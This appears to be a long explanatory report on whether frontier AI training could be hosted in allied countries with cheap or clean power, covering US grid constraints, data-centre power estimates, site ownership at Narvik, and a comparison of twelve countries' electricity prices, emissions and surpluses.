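# Hosting frontier AI training in allied countries with cheap or clean energy

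## What does it mean to host frontier AI training in an allied country?

Frontier AI training is the computing that produces the most capable AI models. It runs in data centres that hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and draw as much electricity as a city, and most of the largest ones are in the United States. Hosting frontier training in an allied country means putting some of those data centres in a friendly country, usually one where electricity is cheap, clean or quick to obtain, while American companies still own or rent the chips. *Allies* such as Norway and Japan have defence treaties with the United States, while *partners* such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) cooperate with it without one.

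### What a training cluster does and what it consumes

A model consists of numbers called *weights*, and training adjusts them. Each chip takes a share of a batch of text or other data, runs it through the model and calculates how the weights should change to improve the model's predictions. The chips pool their results over a very fast network, the software updates the weights, and the next batch begins. A long run repeats this cycle for weeks or months. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and further updates make successful attempts more likely. A *training cluster* is a group of chips with fast enough connections to share this work.

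*Compute* means the capacity of such chips to perform calculations, or the amount of calculation they have done. Because chips differ a lot, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles public data on AI, explains in its *Methodology* that it adds up the 8-bit operations per second that the chips can perform on paper and divides by the H100's figure of about 1.98 quadrillion. Most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers, which are short and quick to process. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e, according to an example in Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The unit is based on specifications, and real performance depends on the task.

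*IT power* is the electrical capacity available to a site's computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overhead. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is the site's total power divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak load for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The largest site it tracks, at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, its total power is roughly 1,240 MW, compared with an average draw of about 800 MW for the city of San Diego.

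Such sites are also very expensive. Epoch AI's cost model puts a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, excluding electricity. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, more than twice the $12 billion for the building, land and utility works.

Running a trained model is called *inference*. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper in a series from the Washington think tank, distinguishes inference from training by how sensitive each is to delay. Inference that answers live queries works better close to the people asking. Training depends far less on location, because no customer is waiting for the result of each step. A signal takes a bit less than a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and return, a negligible delay for a run that lasts months.

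Training is the clearest candidate for moving to where the power is, but some inference could probably follow it. An extra tenth of a second of delay makes very little difference when an AI agent works on a task for an hour, and developers also use a good deal of inference in their own research, where no customer is waiting for a response.

### Location, ownership, operation and use

"Hosting" lumps together four separate facts about a data centre: where the chips are, who owns them, who operates them and who uses them. The location determines which grid supplies the power, which police force is responsible for the site and which courts have jurisdiction over it. The owner decides whom to rent the chips to. The operator runs the site day to day, so its staff can physically reach the machines. The user's data and model weights are on the chips, and anyone who copies the weights has a copy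 of the model.

These four can belong to four different companies from three or four countries. The same split occurs throughout the AI industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the positions that countries occupy in the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to show that the government has control.

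The data centre at Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic, makes a good worked example. It began as an OpenAI project. OpenAI announced it in July 2025 as "Stargate Norway", with 230 MW of planned capacity and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, and gave hydropower, low-cost energy and a cool climate among the reasons for choosing the place. What has become of it since then is more complicated:

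- **Location.** The site is in Norway, a NATO member, and takes its power from the Norwegian grid.
- **Owner.** Nscale, a London company, supplies the chips. Nscale is a *neocloud*, a newer kind of company whose main business is renting out AI chips. It first shared the project equally with Aker, a Norwegian investment company. In March 2026 Aker (2026) transferred its half to Nscale as part of a funding round, after which Aker (2026) expected to hold 27.3% of Nscale's share capital.
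- **Operator.** A new joint venture, Nordscale Operations, will run the site. Nscale's Norwegian subsidiary has 51% of it and the Norwegian energy group Nordkraft 49%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026).
- **User.** Microsoft. OpenAI held talks about the capacity but never concluded a deal, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports, and Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips there on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. Nscale (2026) plans to install them in 2027.

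So an American company will rent American-designed chips from a British company with a large Norwegian shareholder, in a building that a British-Norwegian venture runs in Norway. Whether this is "American compute" has no single answer. American law may well apply to the site through Microsoft, and Norwegian law certainly applies because the site is in Norway. The arrangement is also easy to get wrong. In September, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) described the building contracts (three buildings totalling 100 MW, due for completion in 2027) but still listed OpenAI as the customer.

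The four facts leave open a fifth, which is what the chips will be used for. Microsoft is a *hyperscaler*, one of the largest cloud companies, and it can use rented chips for its own models or rent them to others. At Sines in Portugal, where Start Campus owns the campus and Nscale again supplies the chips, Nscale (2026) describes the deployment as support for Microsoft's European customers, which sounds like ordinary cloud service. A large AI data centre in an allied country may therefore not be used to train frontier models.

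### Where the world's compute is now

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an estimate from customs records that Epoch AI published in October 2026 and summarises in *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including allies and partners. The American share has been rising. It was 78% for the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

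Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

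Hyperscalers build a great deal of capacity abroad, so the 71% is not the share of compute on American soil, even though it is close to 72%. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, puts 55% of worldwide hyperscale capacity in the United States, CIO Dive reported, though that figure covers all cloud computing, not only AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, from data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, image generation and smaller developers' models. The question of allied hosting concerns the compute that frontier developers use, which was growing faster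 than the total.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built and Anthropic uses, as the largest single site in November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second with about 946 MW, though it ranks first by computing capacity, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is third with about 824 MW. The five largest sites by planned final size are also all American, led by Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028. Narvik's full 230 MW would be less than a quarter of what New Carlisle already has. Since mid-2024, the record for a single site's IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

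### How anyone knows this

Companies rarely publish these numbers, so researchers infer them. For individual sites, Epoch AI starts with news reports, building permits and satellite images. An AI data centre gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually sits outside, on the roof or along the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and calculate how much IT power would need that much cooling. When they know the type and number of chips, they instead calculate power from the number of chips and the power each server uses, which is more reliable but less often possible.

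The method works well where someone can check it. For a Google building in Omaha, the cooling model gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit stated. But it can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI first misidentified the type of cooler at Fairwater and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. It expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, which easily includes the estimates for Colossus 2 and Abilene. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain, but Narvik is clearly much smaller than all of them.

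Coverage is a bigger weakness. In early December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Most of its sites are American, and permits are harder to find in many other countries. Epoch AI tries to compensate by including smaller sites abroad. A foreign site on the scale of New Carlisle would be hard to miss in satellite images, but many mid-sized ones may be missing from the database.

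The national shares come from a different method, which combines trade records with domestic production data, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Trade records can trace where the chips go because, as 何 explains, factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. But the records are incomplete. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a pattern that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

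The ownership figures rest on chip makers' accounts and analysts' estimates of who bought what. They count a chip when its maker books the sale, often a few months before anyone switches it on. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point. The figures also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share of ownership from about 5% to about 8%, which closes much of the gap with the customs figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the smuggled total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips.

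Epoch AI notes that counts of chips inside China leave out the compute that Chinese customers rent elsewhere, which American export rules generally allowed as of April 2026. A data centre in a friendly country can therefore serve Chinese customers. All these errors are too small to change the broad picture, in which the United States has several times China's compute and everyone else shares a modest remainder, but they make differences of a few percentage points unreliable.

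### The proposal and what it has to prove

The strongest case for allied hosting is that it would give the United States and its allies more working compute than the United States could power alone. Frontier developers want several times more compute every year. If grid limits, permitting and local politics keep new American sites from being connected as quickly as factories deliver chips, some of those chips will sit idle, waiting for power or a building. Other countries have spare energy and want the business, and Brookings mentions fast permitting and large subsidies among their offers. Training can run there with little loss of performance. American companies would still own and use the chips, while the host would get investment and a stake in the technology. Since most of the money goes into hardware, getting it running a year earlier could matter more than any saving on electricity.

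The main argument for hosting training abroad depends on power being scarce in the United States. Brookings suggests that it is, citing slow grid connections and moratoriums on new data centres among other reasons, but also says that the country has one of the fastest times to power in the world. If American sites come online sooner than foreign ones despite these obstacles, the only remaining reason to go abroad is cheaper or cleaner electricity.

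Allies must also be able to supply the power in time. A country can have plenty of hydropower but no free grid connection near a suitable site. Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, reports that Narvik was still under construction in November 2026, and that Microsoft had by then withdrawn as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre because the power was badly delayed. Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, but the alliance did not speed up the grid connection.

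The last requirement is that someone can govern and defend the data centre and the models trained there. Model weights are worth stealing, and a host government can change its laws or use its position as leverage. A data centre is also a large, fixed and fragile target. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, whether frontier computing has to stay at home depends on the workload and the host, and a training cluster in Norway poses different risks from one in the Gulf.

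## Is the United States short of power for AI?

Many analysts regard electricity as the scarcest input to American AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the "most acutely binding constraint" on the country's computing capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues more narrowly that America has enough electricity but cannot get it to the data centres. A shortage of electricity would force the United States to build data centres abroad or build fewer of them, but if the only problem is delivery, it could also fix that or generate power next to the chips.

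### How much power data centres will need

According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site rose from 237 MW of IT power in August 2024 to 1,037 MW in October 2026. It doubled about once a year, slower than the ten-month doubling time of Epoch AI's fitted trend. The sites now under construction imply even slower growth. Fairwater, the largest of them, should reach its full size in May 2028, so the next doubling would take about a year and a half. But Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, so a fast builder could still start and finish a larger site by then.

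AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *AI energy use*). If the trend continues, American AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by 2030 (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

Forecasts for all American data centres, including those that do not run AI, vary a lot:

- BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033, as Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, gives another forecast the firm made that month, of 194 GW in 2035. In December 2025 the firm had expected only 106 GW by 2035.
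- Goldman Sachs thinks a further 52 GW of capacity could come online in 2028 alone, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory models electricity use from server shipments and the power each server draws in practice, a method that Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, set out. The result is about 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, as Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reports.
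- EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the power industry's research institute, gives a range of 9 to 17% by 2030, up from 4 to 5% today.
- Utilities expected national peak demand to grow by 166 GW in five years, about 90 GW of it from data centres, when Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) added up their forecasts. The same sum in 2022 came to 24 GW.

The forecasts probably disagree partly because they count different things. The laboratory's 11.8% would be about 60 GW of average use at 2026 levels of generation, roughly half of BloombergNEF's 118 GW of capacity, but a data centre's capacity is always higher than its average use. The forecasts also differ in how many announced projects they assume will be built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed sites above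 100 MW and that half of those will reach their planned power, so only about a quarter of the planned total would ever be in use. Utilities' forecasts are the most likely to include projects that are never built, because a developer may apply in several places and build in one. Even in the lower forecasts, data centres roughly double their share of American electricity by 2030.

### What holds projects up

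A developer who wants grid power has to apply for a connection. The grid operator then studies whether it can supply the new load without destabilising the grid, and for a one-gigawatt site the study has to cover the whole system. TBPN Digest's *The AI Power Crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts pending requests at roughly one terawatt. The figure is rough and second-hand, but it is more than the whole country uses on its hottest afternoons, so most of the requests must be speculative. Speculative requests lengthen the wait, which gives every developer a reason to apply earlier and submit more applications.

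A place near the front of the queue helps little if the region has no spare power. The consulting firm ICF thinks that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, have no spare capacity for growth beyond 2027 (Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*). These are some of the places where data centres are growing fastest. S&P Global expects demand from data centres in Texas to rise by 36% in 2026, to 13.5 GW. The 445 GW of new supply that ICF expects by 2030 would provide much less than 445 GW on average, because it is mainly solar and storage. A solar farm produces perhaps a quarter of its rated capacity on average, and a battery only moves electricity from one hour to another.

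Transmission lines take even longer to build. A data centre campus can be built in two years, but a long high-voltage line may take most of a decade because it crosses many owners' land and needs approval from several authorities. A region can therefore have surplus electricity that a data centre a few hundred miles away cannot use. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, the researcher Arismendi-Zambrano describes the constraint as "access to a lot of electricity power, on time, at the right node".

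Every large site also needs transformers to bring the voltage down, and only a few factories make the biggest ones. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, includes equipment shortages among the obstacles that governments should tackle. Similarly, three manufacturers dominate the market for large gas turbines, but buyers have found substitutes. SemiAnalysis counted at least 12 manufacturers with orders of more than 400 MW each for American data centres, according to TBPN Digest.

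Labour looks like the easiest bottleneck to relieve. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, notes that the United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and predicts that high pay will draw enough of them to data centres over the next few years. This seems right for the country as a whole, but less obviously so for a rural county that suddenly needs thousands of electricians. Data centres would also take workers away from other builders.

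### Local opposition

In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause new large data centres, and the pause has taken effect (CBS News, *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order stops state permits for up to a year while regulators write rules on energy, water and environmental effects (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a similar measure earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed moratoriums with little progress, and some counties and towns have adopted temporary bans.

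New York's pause has little direct effect on the industry, since the state has never attracted the biggest sites. A pause in Texas, Ohio or Indiana would matter much more. Local bans can do damage out of proportion to the area they cover, because a developer needs a particular site with a grid connection or a gas pipeline, and a county board can block its use after years of preparation.

Electricity bills are one of the main grievances, and the evidence that data centres raise them is mixed. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. But states with many data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. Market rules explain some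 of the difference. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) explains that utilities in some regions pay generators a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so households can pay more before a data centre is built. Texas relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose much less despite heavy data-centre growth. States could therefore remove part of the grievance by changing who pays and when, without stopping construction.

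### Generating power on site

Developers who cannot wait for the grid increasingly generate their own electricity on site. This *behind-the-meter* power has so far come mostly from natural gas. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days this way, according to Ostrovsky. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. That is more than BloombergNEF expects all American data centres to need in 2030, so much of it will presumably never be built, but it shows how popular the approach has become.

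Anthropic's recent purchase illustrates both the method and its limits. In September 2026 the company agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* story with a single source for the size of the deal. A Texas power supplier, OnePWR Solutions, had ordered the machines from Caterpillar about two years earlier but then lacked the money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had intended to buy electricity from OnePWR and took over the orders instead. It therefore benefited from the two years OnePWR had already waited, and a company that ordered the same machines today might not get them so soon.

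The price works out at $2 billion per gigawatt, compared with $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's cost model. This comparison slightly understates the cost of the generators. They also have to power the cooling, and a site with no grid connection needs spare machines because some will always be broken or under maintenance. One gigawatt of IT power might need 1.6 or 1.7 GW of generators, which would still add less than a tenth to the cost of the site, excluding fuel.

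Reliability is the harder part of generating power on site. An isolated site has only its own generators and usually one gas pipeline, whereas the public grid pools hundreds of power plants, so the loss of one rarely affects a customer. Training adds to the problem because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, which can make the load swing sharply within seconds. Batteries can absorb the swings, and some developers will rely on on-site gas only until the grid connection arrives, then keep the generators as backup.

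The other drawback is pollution. Better Data Center Project estimates that about 80% of the on-site capacity that will serve Anthropic consists of simple-cycle turbines and engines. These burn more gas per unit of electricity than a modern combined-cycle plant, which uses waste heat to generate more power. The group puts the carbon intensity of Anthropic's contracted American power at about 470 to 490 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, compared with a national average of about 350. Its mid-range estimate of emissions in 2028 is 32 million tonnes of CO2, roughly as much as all of California's power stations emit.

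These figures depend heavily on the method. Better Data Center Project assumes that gas and coal plants will generate more to meet any new demand on the grid, unless the customer pays for new clean supply. This is reasonable in the short term, but it would make almost any new American load look dirtier than average. Ostrovsky assigns data centres a share of the existing mix and finds a smaller gap in the same direction, with about 65% of their electricity coming from non-renewable sources, against 57% for the whole grid. As of November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed commitments to renewable power only in Norway and Canada, so the climate argument for hosting abroad has some substance.

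On-site gas generation also harms neighbours through air pollution, which carbon figures don't measure. After xAI installed turbines in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls, nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby districts, and the company now faces a lawsuit over the turbines. So a developer that avoids the wait for a grid connection can still face local opposition.

### The case that the shortage is overstated

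Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than people think, according to Epoch AI's summary. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, says that American supply will "probably" keep up, and gives two main reasons. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so anyone who can afford the chips can afford to pay a lot for power. American generation has also been flat for decades largely because demand was flat, so its low growth is weak evidence about how fast the country could build.

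American construction times support this view. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate *time to power*, the time from a project's approval until its chips are running, for ten countries. The United States takes about 24 months, and only the UAE is faster, at 22. The first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running in 13 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also calculate that developers should accept at least double the usual electricity price to open a year sooner, so even expensive generators can be worthwhile if they save that much time. The time-to-power figures are rough medians from completed and announced projects. They exclude land permitting and planning before construction, when much local opposition would arise, and they describe Texas better than California.

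The existing grid also has spare capacity for most of the year. Americans use roughly 500 GW on average but more than 750 GW on the hottest afternoons, and utilities build for those peaks. Ostrovsky writes that if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at those times, the grid would have room for another 76 GW of demand. That cut is equivalent to a full shutdown for 22 hours a year, which is far less lost computing time than a year's wait for a connection.

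Technical obstacles and existing rules keep some data centres from using power flexibly. A training run has to save its state, slow down and recover without damaging the equipment or losing work. Current prices are set on the assumption that large customers will not respond to them, according to ITIF, and a developer has little reason to offer flexibility unless the utility grants an earlier connection in return. The 76 GW is also a national total, and some of it will be in places without land, fibre or a strong enough local power line. Still, flexible connections need new contracts and software more than new power plants, so they are one of the quickest ways to add supply.

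Federal land is another option. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, for AI data centres and power generation. Advocates of "special compute zones" want to extend the idea by having the government designate areas where any qualifying project would get fast permits. Such zones would take most of the decision away from county boards, but they would not ease the shortage of turbines and transformers. Building on federal land can also trigger a federal environmental review that a private site would avoid.

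### A limit on speed, and what that means

The American share of new AI compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, above its average since 2022. If power had already capped the American build-out, that share should have fallen as new chips went to other countries. The New Carlisle data center also more than doubled its power in the nine months to March 2026. On this evidence, power does not yet limit how much American companies build in total, but it affects how fast, where and how cleanly they build, and raises the price somewhat.

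In plans for later years, however, North America's share has fallen. It accounted for 64% of the planned power in new proposals above 100 MW in the first half of 2026, down from 80% in 2025 (Uptime Institute, 2026). Developers will probably build only about half of these proposals, so they are weaker evidence than chip deliveries. The fall may also reflect foreign governments' ambitions as much as American obstacles. Still, if developers were starting to look abroad, we would expect to see it first in a shift like this.

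Official forecasts also suggest that supply will get tighter. The US Energy Information Administration expects generation to grow by 2.7% in 2026 and only 1.2% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026). The 2027 increase averages about 6 GW for all uses nationwide. The 52 GW of new data-centre capacity that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2028 would need several times as much, even if the chips ran well below full power. Either generation will grow much faster than the agency expects, probably with a lot of on-site gas, or some of that capacity will open late.

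Delays matter more in this industry than in most. If American capacity would otherwise double every year, and every site opens six months late, the country has about 30% less compute at any time. The missing compute eventually comes online, but by then the frontier has advanced. Delays can therefore leave the United States with much less compute in the years that matter to developers, even if they don't limit how much it can eventually build.

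Allied sites would help with this only if they could open sooner than the American sites at the back of the queue. Not every foreign site would add to the total power available for AI, because turbines and transformers are sold on a world market, and a gas-powered data centre in an allied country may take equipment that an American one would have used. Hosting adds the most where a country already generates more electricity than it needs and has a strong grid connection near the surplus.

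## Which allied countries have cheap or clean power to spare?

Of twelve countries that might host American AI training, France has the largest electricity surplus, and Norway has the best mix of low prices, low emissions and cold weather. Canada is the top choice in a global model of where to put new data centres, but its surplus in 2025 was too small to run one site as large as New Carlisle.

Comparable electricity prices are hard to find. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates what energy-intensive industry pays in a handful of places, and Dawn's *Pakistan's industry paying double power costs of US, China, India* lists its figures for 2024. For Australia and Japan, the table below shows 2025 wholesale prices, calculated from ratios in the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*. Wholesale prices exclude network charges and taxes, so large customers in those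 two countries pay more than the table suggests. Most of the carbon intensities are IEA figures from *2025 Electricity Emission Factors*, a list from the engineering company ABB. That list labels its Korean figure as North Korea's, so the table omits it.

| Country | Generation (TWh a year) | Industrial price (US cents per kWh) | Carbon intensity (g CO2 per kWh) | Fossil share | Climate | Main limit on new large loads |
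|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 625 | – | 119 | 23% | Cold | Small surplus, drought |
| Norway | 161 | 4.7 | 6 to 30 | 1% | Cold | Power lines between regions |
| Sweden | 171 | EU average 11.5 | – | 1% | Cold | Power lines from north to south |
| Finland | 82 | EU average 11.5 | 42 | 4% | Cold | Transmission bottlenecks |
| Iceland | 19 | – | – | 0% | Cold | Tiny, isolated grid |
| France | 570 | EU average 11.5 | 41 | 5% | Mild | Number of sites with a strong connection |
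| Australia | 286 | 5.8 (wholesale) | 583 | 61% | Mostly hot | Clean supply |
| Japan | 1,030 | 7.6 (wholesale) | 448 | 67% | Hot summers | Reliance on imported fuel |
| South Korea | 625 | – | – | 60% | Hot summers | Late transmission lines |
| India | 2,082 | 6.3 | 747 | 73% | Hot | Late transmission lines, fast-growing demand |
| UAE | 177 | – | – | 68% | Very hot | War risk |
| Saudi Arabia | 455 | – | – | 98% | Very hot | War risk, very little clean supply |
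| *United States* | *4,520* | *6.3* | *about 350* | *57%* | *Varied* | *Local grid connections* |

Generation and fossil shares are for 2025, except those for Iceland, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are for 2024. A dash means no reliable comparable figure was available.

### Cheap, clean and efficient

Norway is the only country in the table where industrial electricity is clearly cheaper than in America, by about a quarter. India's price is the same as America's, and the EU average is almost twice as high. The EU average is a poor guide to Sweden and Finland, which had so much wind and hydropower in 2024 that wholesale prices were negative for 7 to 8% of hours, so generators paid customers to take electricity. Negative prices became much rarer in both countries in 2025. Aluminium smelters, which are located where electricity is cheap, have long operated in Quebec and Iceland, which is indirect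 evidence of low prices in Canada and Iceland.

America's price advantage has probably grown since then. The war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Changemakr's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* reports that average spot prices in the EU and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while American wholesale prices barely changed. An ally that burns imported gas is therefore unlikely to offer a developer cheaper power than Texas.

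The cleanest grids run on hydropower, nuclear power or both. Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland and France get 5% or less of their electricity from fossil fuels. Canada gets 23%, but its provinces range from those with almost pure hydropower, such as Quebec, to those that rely on gas, such as Alberta. The IEA puts the world average at 435 grams of CO2 per kWh for 2025. India's and Australia's grids emit more than that, and Japan's is close to it.

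Some Gulf countries have cleaner electricity than others. Gas fell from 97% of the UAE's electricity in 2019 to 68% in 2024 as nuclear and solar power expanded, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) by Ember, an energy research group. If the UAE's gas plants emit about 500 grams per kWh, its average is roughly 340 grams, about the same as America's. Saudi Arabia still gets about a third of its electricity from oil, so its average must be well above the UAE's.

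A data centre's efficiency depends partly on the climate. In a cold country, outside air or cool water can carry away the heat for most of the year, while a site in the Gulf has to run chillers, which raises its PUE. The financial effect is small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a hot climate adds $60 million to the lifetime cost of a 100 MW data centre, relative to Finland's climate, compared with a total value of roughly $10 billion. Liquid-cooled AI chips can also be cooled with fairly warm water, which should narrow the difference.

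Countries often have some of these qualities but not others. India has cheap power but a dirty grid and a hot climate, while France has clean power that may cost considerably more than America's. A developer that wants to cut emissions would therefore choose a different country from this table than one that wants to cut costs, unless both chose Norway.

### One gigawatt on two grids

A site with 1 GW of IT power that runs at full load all year uses 1 GW times its PUE times 8,760 hours of electricity. Its emissions are that electricity use times the grid's carbon intensity.

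- **Hydro grid, PUE of 1.1.** The site uses 1 × 1.1 × 8,760 = 9,636 GWh, or 9.6 TWh. At Norway's 30 grams per kWh, it emits about 0.29 million tonnes of CO2 a year.
- **Gas grid, PUE of 1.4.** The site uses 1 × 1.4 × 8,760 = 12,264 GWh, or 12.3 TWh. Algeria gets almost all its electricity from gas, and ABB lists it at 500 grams per kWh. At that rate the site emits about 6.1 million tonnes.

The gas site emits 21 times as much as the hydro site. Its higher PUE accounts for a factor of only 1.27, and the carbon intensity of its grid accounts for a factor of 16.6. Still, efficiency matters more on a dirty grid. Lowering the gas site's PUE to 1.1 would cut its emissions by 1.3 million tonnes a year, several times the hydro site's total emissions. A site with a PUE of 1.2 on the average American grid would emit about 3.7 million tonnes a year.

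The hydro figure depends on what it includes. *Electricity Grid Review 2025*, from Electricity Maps, a company that tracks power flows, gives 30.1 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour for Norway in 2025, counting other greenhouse gases and imported electricity. Enerdata, an energy data company, puts Norwegian generation at 6 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in 2024. At that rate, the hydro site would emit less than 0.06 million tonnes, and the gap would grow to a factor of about 100.

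Both figures are grid averages, which can understate the emissions from new demand, as they can in the United States. Norway and France export their surplus power. If a data centre uses some of it, plants abroad must generate more to compensate, and some of those plants burn gas. If gas plants replaced all 9.6 TWh that the hydro site uses, they would emit 4.8 million tonnes, which is most of what the gas site emits. The EU's cap on emissions should limit the overall rise, and a developer can avoid the problem by paying for new wind or hydropower. But moving to a clean grid does not by itself cut global emissions by as much as the averages suggest.

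### Why a national surplus is not a connection

France generated about 93 TWh more than it used in 2025. A site with a gigawatt of IT power would need 9.6 TWh a year, so France's surplus could in theory supply nine. Statistics Canada's *Electricity generation from combustibles and renewables sharply increase amid another dry year* (2026) reports that Canada generated 625.2 TWh, of which 618.3 TWh was available for domestic use. The remaining 7 TWh or so would not supply even one site. *Electricity 101* (2026), from the industry trade body Electricity Canada, puts net exports at 12.4 TWh, which is enough for one.

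The supply of spare hydropower depends a lot on rain. Drought kept Canadian hydropower at 343.4 TWh in 2025, barely above the previous year's record low. Moja Norwegia's *Norway sets record for electricity production and exports, helped by warm 2025* reports from official statistics that Norway set records for generation and exports that year, partly because its reservoirs held a lot of water at the start of the year. A data centre needs power in dry years too, so one year's surplus is a poor basis for a twelve-year investment.

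The surplus also has to reach the site. Norway is divided into several price zones with limited transmission between them. In 2025 the western zone sent about 13 TWh more to the zone around Oslo than it received, according to Electricity Maps. A data centre near the western dams could use that electricity locally, while one near Oslo would compete with the city for transmission capacity from the west. Even a site near the dams would need its own high-voltage connection and a substation with enough free capacity, which no national statistic measures.

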